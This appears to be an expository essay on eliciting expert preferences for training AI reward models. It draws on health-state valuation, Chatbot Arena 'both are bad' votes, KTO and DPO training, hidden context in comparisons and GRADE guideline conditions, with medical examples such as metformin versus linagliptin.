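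The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a state of health with five digits, one each for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. In the version for children, each digit runs from 1 (no problems) to 3 (the most severe problems), so 11111 is full health and 33333 is the worst state. Choices between pairs of states show which is better and roughly by how much, but they can't show whether either is worse than dead. A scale built from such choices has no zero and no natural unit, just as a reward model's scores have an undetermined constant.

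One remedy is to ask about death directly. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2013) had 400 adults in Barcelona choose between two health states and then say whether each was worse than dead. In one pair, 85% preferred one of the states. Only 2% considered that state worse than dead, and 15% considered the other worse than dead, so most people who turned down the other state still thought it better than being dead.

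About half of the participants called no state worse than dead, and such answers can make the model's estimates unreliable. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) explain why in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, using a survey of people aged 65 and over in England. Someone who believes that life is always worth living will prefer any living state to death with a probability of exactly 1. The standard formula gives that probability only if the gap in utility between the two is infinite. Pooling her answers with other people's produces a finite estimate of the gap, but the estimate depends heavily on the share of people like her in the sample. When Flynn and colleagues varied that share, the estimated values of the worst states switched between better and worse than dead.

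Time trade-off questions avoid some of this difficulty by varying the length of life. An interviewer asks whether you would rather live ten years in a given health state or fewer years in full health, and changes the smaller number until you are indifferent. If that happens at seven years, the state's value is 7/10, or 0.7. If you would rather die at once than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before it begins, as *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes. If you are then indifferent between those twenty years and six years in full health, you are giving up four healthy years to avoid the state, so its value is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

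These values affect which treatments patients can get. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) used time trade-off interviews with 1,200 UK adults. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports a value of −0.567 for the worst possible state. NICE advises the health service in England on which medicines are worth their cost. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt a value set for this version of the questionnaire, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

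### Where to put the zero

Researchers often collect many choices between health states and anchor them with a smaller number of time trade-off answers. In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15,000 choices by 1,001 adults, who judged the states as they would affect a ten-year-old child. Another 203 adults valued ten of the states by time trade-off.

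On the scale derived from the choices, full health scores 0, and the most severe level of each of the five problems subtracts between 1.31 points (self-care) and 3.42 points (pain). The worst state combines all five and scores −11.38. In the time trade-off interviews, where full health is 1, people gave this state an average value of −0.232, which is 1.232 below full health. One point on the choice scale therefore equals 1.232/11.38, or about 0.108, on the time trade-off scale.

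That calculation relies on a single state. Wong and colleagues instead fitted a line to all ten states, which made each point on the choice scale worth about 0.105 and put the worst state at −0.200. State 31133, which combines the most severe problems with mobility, pain and mood, scores −7.79 on the choice scale. Its final value is 1 − 7.79 × 0.105, or about 0.18, which makes it better than dead.

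The choices alone are equally consistent with other conclusions. In similar studies, the worst state was worth 0.288 in Japan and −0.691 in Slovenia, although people in both countries ranked the five kinds of problem in the same order of importance as people in Hong Kong. The last two columns show what the Hong Kong results would be if the worst state had those values.

| State | Score from choices | Hong Kong value | Worst state as in Japan | Worst state as in Slovenia |
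|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22232 | −5.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 31133 | −7.79 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| 33233 | −9.79 | −0.03 | 0.39 | −0.45 |
| 33333 | −11.38 | −0.20 | 0.29 | −0.69 |

The order of the states and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same in every column. But none of these four states is worse than dead with the Japanese anchor, while three are with the Slovenian one.

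The anchoring method can matter as much as the country. In *Immediate Death*, Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025) analysed one set of choices by 970 adults in Trinidad and Tobago in four ways. The value of the worst state was 0.34, −0.21, −0.54 or −1.03, depending on whether they anchored the scale on immediate death or on length of life, and on whether they allowed for people caring less about distant years. Anchoring on length of life and allowing for that impatience gave −0.54, the closest value to the −0.61 from separate time trade-off interviews. The researchers suggest dropping comparisons with immediate death, partly because people interpret them in different ways.

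A team that collects physicians' judgements can use the same general approach, asking mostly for comparisons and anchoring them with a smaller number of questions about acceptability. In Hong Kong, 203 people were enough to anchor the choices of 1,001. AI answers would need more anchors because the zero point of a reward model can shift from one prompt to the next, whereas EQ-5D states all lie on one scale because the same five attributes describe them. The physicians would have to take at least one answer to each patient's question and judge whether it meets the standard for sending.

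## "Both are bad" votes on AI answers

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, people can reject both options, as many of the patients in the health studies could. A visitor writes a question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor presses one of four buttons to say that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

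The voters are members of the public, and nobody checks whether they know the subject they ask about. Their votes show what happens when people use a reject-both option hundreds of thousands of times, but not how often a physician would reject both answers to a question about apixaban.

### A threshold for the better answer

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu model the vote with an acceptability threshold. A voter sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B, and will accept nothing below r. She presses "both are bad" if

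max(q_A, q_B) < r

which means that even the better answer falls short. Otherwise she picks the better one. (This simple version leaves out ties.)

If two answers score 4 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The "both are bad" button records that neither answer met the voter's threshold, which a forced choice would miss. But like "neither" in a patient survey, it doesn't show which option is less bad.

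According to this model, "both are bad" votes can become more common if voters raise their thresholds, if they look more closely and notice more faults, or if the answers get worse.

### Same models, harsher verdicts

To rule out the third reason, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that companies promise not to change. They analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models from May 2023 to August 2024, and compared each pair only with itself at other times. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

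The order of the models was much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Voters rejected both answers far more often in August than in January, but those who picked a winner favoured the stronger model as often as before. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, but that year had few votes and few models. The share is also an average over many pairs, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

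The researchers tried to explain the rise in other ways:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for the question's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models with published, fixed weights | 2.12 |
| Pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
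| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |

Harder questions, changes in how companies run their models and changes to the website therefore don't seem to account for it. The evidence on question difficulty is the weakest, because the dataset contains difficulty labels but not the questions themselves. People may have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss.

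The last two rows matter because the site's newer visitors might be fussier than its early ones. The rise also appears among 24,508 voters the researchers could follow for at least a month. They identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same home or office.

Later newcomers were harsher too. The chance that people rejected both answers in their first vote rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They had probably become used to better AI elsewhere, although the data don't record what else they used. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so their standards seem to have changed slowly.

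The models on the site were improving fast. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so that share alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Correcting the drift

Models that never change can also serve as a reference. For each of 18 such models, Chen and colleagues estimated the month-to-month rise in "both are bad" votes on pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted this shared rise from the model's own figures. If rejections rise by 8 points on one model's pairs and by 7 points on all other pairs, only 1 point of the rise is specific to that model.

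Before the correction, the rise averaged 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, it averaged 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The correction removes anything that affects all the pairs alike, so it works whether people have raised their standards or started asking harder questions. But it can also remove information that a developer wants. If people now expect more from AI because they use it for more demanding work, an answer that satisfied them in 2023 is less useful to them. The researchers suggest reporting two figures, one for a fixed standard and one for the current standard.

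### Draws that mix success and failure

Analysts often group "tie" and "both are bad" votes together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from the same platform, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign of equal skill, so they move the two models' ratings closer together. The researchers found that ignoring draws made the ratings better at predicting later results, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

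They also had an AI model, GPT-4.1, grade 3,000 of the questions. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions, and 1.35 times as likely on the questions whose answers depended least on opinion. The gap in rating between the two models being compared had little effect. A draw therefore depends more on the question than on whether the models are equally skilled.

It is less clear what kind of draw this was, because Tang and colleagues count only wins, losses and draws and never mention "both are bad". They almost certainly merged the two kinds, since draws make up 30–40% of their data, and ties and "both are bad" together made up 35.7% of the votes from 2023 and 2024.

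Merging ties with "both are bad" votes could hide the effect of difficulty, because an easy question tends to produce two good answers and a hard one may produce two bad ones. In the data that Chen and colleagues studied, "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English questions and 17.2% on English questions in general. If ties become rarer as questions get harder while "both are bad" votes become more common, the total may barely change. This may be why Tang and colleagues found nothing unusual about draws on the hardest questions.

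Leaderboards also merge ties with "both are bad" votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model, then asked people at a research conference and online to compare the results. Of the 1,291 votes that passed their checks, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad". The researchers counted each of these as half a win for both models, as Arena's own leaderboard does. This may do little harm to a ranking, but it hides whether both models succeeded or both failed.

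The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve the models. They could see which votes were "both are bad", but nine of the ten agents used training methods that need a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a "both are bad" vote has no preferred answer.

### Using rejections to set a zero

The fourth button can supply the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, built a system that reads a question and predicts how well each of 130 models would do on it. To make use of "both are bad" votes, they imagined an extra, bad model whose score is always zero. The probability that a voter rejects both answers is then

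P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the two real models' scores on that question. This is the formula for opting out of a choice experiment, with the utility of opting out set to zero.

If two AI models score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 9% chance that a voter rejects both answers. If they score −5 and −6, the chance is 99%. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two pairs identically because it uses only the difference between scores. But the scale's zero point depends on the voters, so if they become pickier, an AI model's score will fall even if the model hasn't changed.

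### Training on two unacceptable answers

A forced choice between two unacceptable answers still trains the model to favor one of them. Whether this helps depends on what other answers the model could have generated.

Suppose that when the 82-year-old man asks about apixaban, a model gives answer A 50% of the time, answer B 40% of the time, and answer C 10% of the time. Answer C tells him to call his clinic before taking anything. A physician sees only A and B. She would send neither, but thinks B is less dangerous.

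The table uses the standard formula for the best achievable model, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is 1, and C has a score of 0 throughout because nobody has judged it. The other scores are invented for illustration.

| What the developer records | Scores of A and B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 50% | 40% | 10% |
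| "B is better" | −1 and 1 | 13% | 79% | 7% |
| A tie | 0 and 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| "Both are unacceptable" | −1 and −1 | 43% | 34% | 23% |

The forced choice makes the most dangerous answer much rarer, but it nearly doubles the share of B, which the physician would also have rejected, and makes C, the one safe answer, less common. Recording a tie leaves the shares unchanged. Marking both answers as unacceptable more than doubles the share of C, although the physician never saw it.

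The result depends on C's score. If the reward model had learned from other questions to favor answers that advise calling a clinic, it might give C a high score, and the forced choice would do less damage. Rejecting both answers also carries a risk, because it makes every other answer more likely, including any that are worse than A. Rejecting both works best if the developer also has some examples of acceptable answers.

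### Learning from one answer at a time

Some training methods use labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" directly. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). Each training example is a question, one answer, and a label marking the answer as desirable or undesirable. They named the method after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

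The method doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses the quantity

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it gave before training. So r starts at zero, and becomes negative if the answer becomes less likely. Without the optional weights, the loss for one answer is

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) if the answer is desirable
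- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

where z is the reference point, a measure of how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off.

Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, also needs no reward model but learns from comparisons. Its loss is −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)). If both answers in a pair are unacceptable and training halves the probability of each, r falls from 0 to −0.69 for both. Under Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, with both answers labelled undesirable, β = 1 and z = 0, the loss for each falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so training favours this change. Under direct preference optimisation, the loss stays at 0.69 because the difference between the two values of r is still zero. It can fall only if the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

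Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their method did as well as direct preference optimisation, or better, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But they mostly tested it on comparisons they had split up, assuming that every winner was desirable and every loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive. Even a pair of dangerous answers would have produced one "desirable" example. Their results show that single labels can train a model about as well as comparisons can, but not how much a model gains from an expert's real verdicts on what is acceptable.

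Another of their experiments is more relevant to an expert who rejects most of what she reads. They threw away up to 90% of the desirable answers, gave the remaining ones more weight, and still got better results than with direct preference optimisation on the full data. A model can therefore learn from a dataset of mostly rejections.

With this method, a model learns very little from an answer whose r is far from the reference point, because the curve is almost flat there. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it may also fail to learn from difficult examples that matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the method when the feedback already comes as yes-or-no labels, especially if one label is much more common. They expect direct preference optimisation to work better when the feedback comes as comparisons with little noise and few contradictions.

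### Labels in current use

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the method to diffusion models, which produce text by refining a whole passage in steps. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to programming, where running the code can show whether an answer is acceptable.

Developers can also collect both a comparison and a label for the same pair. When Meta gathered safety data for Llama 2 in 2023, its annotators picked the better answer, and the company also recorded whether both answers were safe, neither was, or only the preferred one was. Many newer datasets have no such label. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could mark two answers as "about the same", but they could say that both were bad only in an optional note.

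Experts can also label answers first, and researchers can then build comparisons from the labels. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked with seven specialists in fields such as Islamic ethics, theology and law, who all had doctorates or were studying for them. The specialists put questions to three models at a time and marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If any answer was unacceptable, they supplied a good one, usually by writing or editing it themselves. The researchers then built 5,386 training pairs, each with an accepted answer as the winner and an unacceptable one as the loser.

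This procedure never compares two unacceptable answers with each other. A physician would mark both apixaban answers as unacceptable and write the reply that tells the man to call his clinic, and both would rank below it. This takes her far longer than a click, and the training pairs brought little measurable benefit. When the researchers used them to further train a model that had already learned from the specialists' answers, judges preferred the new model in 28.0% of cases and the old one in 20.9%, but the difference was not significant.

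The three senior specialists also judged the finished models. They could choose "tie" only if both answers were good, and "both fail" if both were bad. The table gives their verdicts on 150 questions, comparing a baseline model with one that had learned from the specialists' answers.

| Judge | Baseline better | Trained model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 35% | 25% | 32% |
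| Second | 14% | 58% | 22% | 6% |
| Third | 22% | 61% | 12% | 5% |

The first judge rejected both answers more than five times as often as the others did. Yet all three favoured the trained model, which won 83%, 81% and 73% of the verdicts that named a winner. In these totals, the judges resemble doctors who agree on which eye looks worse but not on where disease begins. On individual questions, however, the judges' agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.18. They had also helped write the standard they were applying, and length may have swayed them, since the trained model's answers were more than twice as long on average.

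Sencar and colleagues could also use "both fail" votes to look for answers that extra training had made worse. When the third judge compared the baseline with the model that had also learned from the training pairs, the judge rejected both answers on 16 questions. On 10 of those, the same judge had preferred the earlier trained model to the baseline. The extra training may have spoiled some good answers, although an inconsistent judge could produce the same pattern. The researchers could not have identified these cases if the only options had been the two models and a tie.

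### A verdict needs a date

One could conclude from the Arena votes that developers should avoid absolute verdicts. People's standards kept shifting, while the meaning of comparisons stayed the same. Doctors' cut-points for plus disease also shifted between 2007 and 2016. Pooling "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2026 mixes different standards.

But the comparisons were stable only because they left out how often people rejected both answers. Between January and August 2024, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 points, and the votes for a winner didn't reflect the rise. A company that needs to know whether its answers are good enough to send can't find out from a measure that stays the same when people stop accepting them.

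It makes more sense to keep the verdicts and record who made each one and when, since the first specialist's "both fail" meant something different from the third's. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every pair. They also note that their unchanged models kept receiving new questions, so a fixed set of questions and answers would be a stricter reference. A team of physicians could judge the same 50 saved answers every few months. If they reject 10 in January and 15 in July, a similar rise in rejections of a new model's answers would not mean that the model had got worse.

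Sometimes the July verdicts will be the right ones. If new evidence about a drug appears in the spring, physicians should reject answers they used to accept, and the developer should replace the old labels instead of correcting the new ones.

A developer could also turn an absolute verdict into a comparison by setting every new answer against a saved reply that only just meets the standard. But an expert would first have to judge which reply that is, and that judgment would need a date too.

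## Preferences that depend on facts the question leaves out

A man newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks which drug he should start with. Answer M recommends metformin and answer L recommends linagliptin. The physician comparing them would choose M for most patients, because metformin is cheap and doctors have decades of experience with it. But the kidneys clear metformin from the body, and if they work poorly, the drug can build up and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Doctors estimate kidney function with a number called the eGFR, which is about 90 or more in a healthy young adult, and they should not prescribe metformin when it is below 30. Linagliptin leaves the body mostly through the gut, so weak kidneys matter much less. The better answer is M at an eGFR of 90 and L at 20, but the man's question doesn't give his eGFR.

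The physician has a conditional preference, one that holds only if some further fact is true. This is different from finding the answers incomparable. The oncologist couldn't rank the two cancer treatments even with every test result, but this physician could rank M and L as soon as someone told her one number.

The small-improvement test can't distinguish these two cases. If the developer adds a useful sentence to M, the expert still won't choose it, because it would still be wrong for a man with an eGFR of 20. Improving L doesn't make her choose L either, so she responds just as someone who finds the answers incomparable would. Asking her what she would need to know does distinguish the cases.

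A physician forced to choose between two drugs has to guess any relevant facts the question leaves out. Physicians who agree completely about when to use each drug may choose differently because they picture different patients. One person can also give inconsistent answers if she makes one assumption today and another tomorrow, as Keswani and colleagues point out in their study of decisions about kidney transplants.

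### One score for two kinds of patient

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the judges' choices but that the reward model isn't given. This can be a fact about the patient, who the judge is, or which instructions she was following.

Suppose physicians compare answers while looking at real patients' charts, and the dataset keeps each patient's question but not the chart. Four in five patients have healthy kidneys. A third answer, T, tells the man to have a blood test before starting either drug. T always leads to the right drug but loses a point for the delay. The values in the table are invented.

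| Answer | Value with healthy kidneys (80%) | Value with poor kidneys (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (metformin) | 10 | −50 | −2 | 0.70 |
| T (test first) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| L (linagliptin) | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.30 |

The last column predicts what the reward model will learn. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores put answers in the same order as their Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. An answer's Borda count is

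BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a,b)

where n is the number of answers in the pool, p(a,b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and an answer scores ½ against itself. M beats both other answers whenever the kidneys are healthy, so its count is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.70.

The reward model therefore ranks M first, although M has the lowest average value. A language model trained with it would learn to recommend metformin without a blood test, and one patient in five would get a drug that the test would have shown they shouldn't take.

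The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, so the Borda count is only a guide to what a reward model learns from them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its percentile rank in the pool for each kind of patient, averaged across the kinds of patient. M comes last for patients with poor kidneys whether its value to them is −50 or 8, so the comparisons don't reflect how much harm M does.

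One example is an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on their answers makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This helps most students slightly but seriously harms those who need the grant.

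Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data. In the table, for example, changing M's value for patients with poor kidneys from −50 to 8 would leave every comparison the same but raise M's average to 9.6, making it the best answer.

Hidden context isn't always harmful. If it shifts each answer's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, the reward model will normally still rank the answers correctly by average value. Momentary lapses of attention may work roughly this way. Kidney function doesn't, because it changes the value of M by 60 points without changing the value of T. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving little weight to extreme values can be an advantage, since catering to the group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

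The reward model's ranking of two answers also depends on the other answers in the pool. Suppose the pool contains only M and L, and 60% of patients have healthy kidneys, so M wins 60% of the comparisons. The developer then adds a copy of L with a small mistake, which every physician ranks just below L. The physicians' preferences between M and L haven't changed, so M still beats L 60% of the time. But M's Borda count is now 0.57 and L's is 0.63, because L always beats the faulty copy and M beats it only 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores L higher than M.

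Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons alone, however many are collected, can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Suppose half the physicians rank the answers M, T, L and the other half rank them L, T, M. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. If each physician ranks all three answers, only two of the six possible orders appear, whereas random ranking would produce all six.

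### Looking for hidden context in old labels

A developer can check an existing dataset for hidden context without asking the experts anything new. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer an average score and a spread instead of a single number. They then use Thurstone's formula, with the correlation between the two answers' scores set to zero, to calculate the chance that one answer beats the other. A wide spread suggests that an answer's value depends on information missing from the model's input.

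They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers had compared replies from an AI assistant. The workers had picked the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one model on each half and a third on the mixture, with no record of which instruction applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture, which indicated that information was missing.

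The missing instruction also affected how reward models scored harmful replies. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving a harmful reply, and paired each harmful reply with a safe one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of the prompts when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% when trained on both.

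In another version of the method, scoring each reply near the bottom of its range cut that rate to 13.4%. The model then correctly identified the reply people found more helpful in 66.2% of cases, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Scoring this way would also count against recommending metformin without a test, because that answer's value can fall as low as −50.

A wide spread doesn't show what is missing, because an unrecorded eGFR, a difference of opinion between physicians or careless clicking could each produce one. An expert still has to read the answers with the widest spreads and work out why people disagreed, but this takes much less time than reviewing the whole dataset.

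### What seriously ill patients want

Doctors who discuss life-sustaining treatment with patients usually ask about a specific procedure. In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, Fried and colleagues (2002) varied the outcome of treatment. They questioned 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or lung disease, and told them that they would die of their illness without treatment.

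Nearly all the patients (98.7%) wanted a treatment that had a low burden and would restore their current health. The burden depended on the length of the hospital stay, the amount of testing and how invasive the procedures were. Of the patients who wanted this treatment, 11.2% would refuse it if the burden were high, 74.4% if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if they would survive with cognitive impairment.

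About 223 people said yes to the first version of the question, and about 198 of them said no to the last. If the researchers had just asked whether patients wanted treatment that could keep them alive, the result would have depended on which outcome each patient imagined. The fact a question needs to include isn't always obvious. Recording the patients' diagnoses, for example, would not have helped, because preferences did not differ by diagnosis.

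People may also guess the missing fact wrongly and answer without hesitating. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients*, a review, describes a study that asked patients aged 65 or over whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The share who wanted it fell from 41% to 22% once they learned that the chance of survival was 10–17%. Presumably many had assumed better odds. An "I need more information" button would not have revealed the mistake, because they didn't know they needed any.

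Pooling answers from different situations can give an average that describes few people. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of many studies, found that about half of the patients wanted life-sustaining treatment. But patients tended to refuse it in studies of older or weaker people and to accept it in studies of people in more stable condition. The studies also worded their questions differently.

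Some facts, however, make little difference to most people. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 5,373 older adults in the United States about life-prolonging treatment if they had severe disability and if they had severe pain. It found that 69% would reject treatment in both situations, while 5.3% would accept it only if they were disabled. A survey that didn't specify the situation would lose little information about most of these people.

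All these participants were patients or members of the public, and they were the authorities on how they wanted to live. A physician's preference between metformin and linagliptin depends on medical facts, so someone else can check the conditions she places on it.

### How guideline panels write conditions down

Panels of medical experts have to recommend treatments for patients they will never meet. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has two strengths of recommendation. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) explain in *GRADE guidelines* that a panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes all or almost all informed people would make the recommended choice. It makes a weak or conditional one if it believes most would, but a substantial number would not.

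Taking folate before and during pregnancy gets a strong recommendation because it prevents serious birth defects, costs little and has no proven adverse effects. Chemotherapy for early breast cancer gets a conditional one because, although most women would choose it, an appreciable number think the small chance of living longer doesn't justify the side effects.

A recommendation can depend on the patient's values, the available resources or the setting. Two panels writing for the same set of guidelines gave opposite advice about two drugs that prevent blood clots, based on the same trial. The stroke panel chose clopidogrel over aspirin and wrote that it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The peripheral artery disease panel chose aspirin and wrote that it placed a high value on not spending a lot for small benefits. A forced choice would have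 recorded only one vote for each drug. The written explanations show that the panels disagreed about how much a small benefit is worth, so a hospital can use the recommendation that fits its own priorities.

Andrews and colleagues encourage panels to make a recommendation wherever possible, because a panel that declines leaves readers without guidance. For the same reason, a conditional recommendation is often better than none.

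A conditional recommendation, though, may mean either that the right choice varies from patient to patient or that researchers don't yet know enough. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a newer and simpler version of the system, advises panels to make nearly all recommendations conditional when the evidence is of low certainty. A "depends" button would be ambiguous in the same way, so a developer who offers one should ask experts what the choice depends on.

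Andrews and colleagues also say that clinicians should spend more time on decisions involving conditional recommendations, to make sure that each choice reflects the patient's own values. Doctors can't safely guess those values. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. If a choice between two AI answers depends on what the patient wants, even an excellent physician may not be able to supply that information.

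### When one case depends on the others

The missing fact can also be how the system answers other people, which a comparison of two answers to one person doesn't show. A physician might accept an AI answer that recommends an antibiotic for one doubtful throat infection, but object to a system that recommends one for every such infection, because heavy use makes bacteria resistant. She might also accept either "see a doctor today" or "see a doctor this week" for a mild symptom, as long as men and women with the same symptom get the same advice.

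Flanigan and Si study this problem for decision rules, which assign an outcome to every possible case. They call a priority inseparable if the outcome it favours in one case can depend on the outcomes the rule assigns in other cases. One example is equality between people, which they illustrate with two recipients and two goods.

The recipients are Ana and Ben. Each good is equally useful to both of them, and one of four possible rules decides who gets it. The developer wants to learn the views of Ana's sister, who gives equality a weight of 90% and loyalty to her family a weight of 10%. A rule's regret is how far its total falls short of the best total.

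| First good | Second good | Equality | Family | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ben | Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ana | Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The developer asks her who should get the first good. Equality favours whoever won't get the second one, but the question doesn't say who that is. She considers both possibilities, and they cancel out exactly. Only loyalty to her family is left, so she picks Ana. She picks Ana for the second good for the same reason.

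The developer concludes that Ana should get everything, although the sister cares far more about equality than about family. This rule has a regret of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the worst possible rule. If the weight on family is ε, the regrets are 1 − 3ε/2 and 1 − ε/2. (The regret printed in the paper for the worst rule is 1 − ε, but the paper's own definitions give 1 − ε/2.) As ε approaches zero, the sister cares more about equality, but the rule the developer learns from her becomes almost as bad as the worst one.

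Flanigan and Si prove that this holds for any priority whose evidence cancels in the same way on every question. Someone who holds such a priority gives the same pattern of answers as someone who doesn't, except that their answers may look more or less noisy. So no analysis of case-by-case comparisons can recover the priority's weight, however many comparisons the developer collects.

If the evidence doesn't cancel exactly, it can mislead. Suppose someone dividing two goods wants Ana to get 55% and Ben 45%. Flanigan and Si measure how far a rule misses these targets by adding up the squared errors, which gives 0.005 for an even split, 0.405 if Ana gets both goods and 0.605 if Ben does. If Ben is getting the second good, giving Ana the first reduces the error by 0.600. If Ana is getting the second, giving Ben the first reduces it by 0.400. A person who weighs these two possibilities equally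 picks Ana for the first good and, by the same reasoning, for the second. Their answers seem to show that they want Ana to get everything, although they want a nearly even split.

These mathematical results concern very simple problems and don't establish how often physicians hold such priorities when they judge AI answers. They also assume that people weigh every possible way of handling the other cases equally. A real person may know that Ana got the last good, or may remember picking her a minute ago and choose Ben this time. But the sister's preference depends on the rest of the rule, so her difficulty would disappear if the question told her that Ben was getting the second good.

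### Supplying the missing fact

The easiest remedy is to show the judge only what the AI model will see. Physicians who had the charts preferred M to T for four patients in five because they knew that the kidneys were healthy. A physician who sees only the man's question has to allow for poor kidneys, and would choose the blood test. This remedy takes no extra time, but it depends on her knowing roughly how common poor kidneys are. She could be wrong about that, just as the patients were who overestimated their chances of resuscitation.

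Alternatively, the developer can state the fact in the question. Andrews and colleagues tell guideline panels to always specify the population, and to specify the alternative unless it is obvious. In their example, the strength of a recommendation to measure a patient's urine every hour after kidney failure may depend on whether the alternative is every two hours or once a day. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* similarly concludes that patients should hear about the burden and likely outcomes of treatment when doctors ask what they want.

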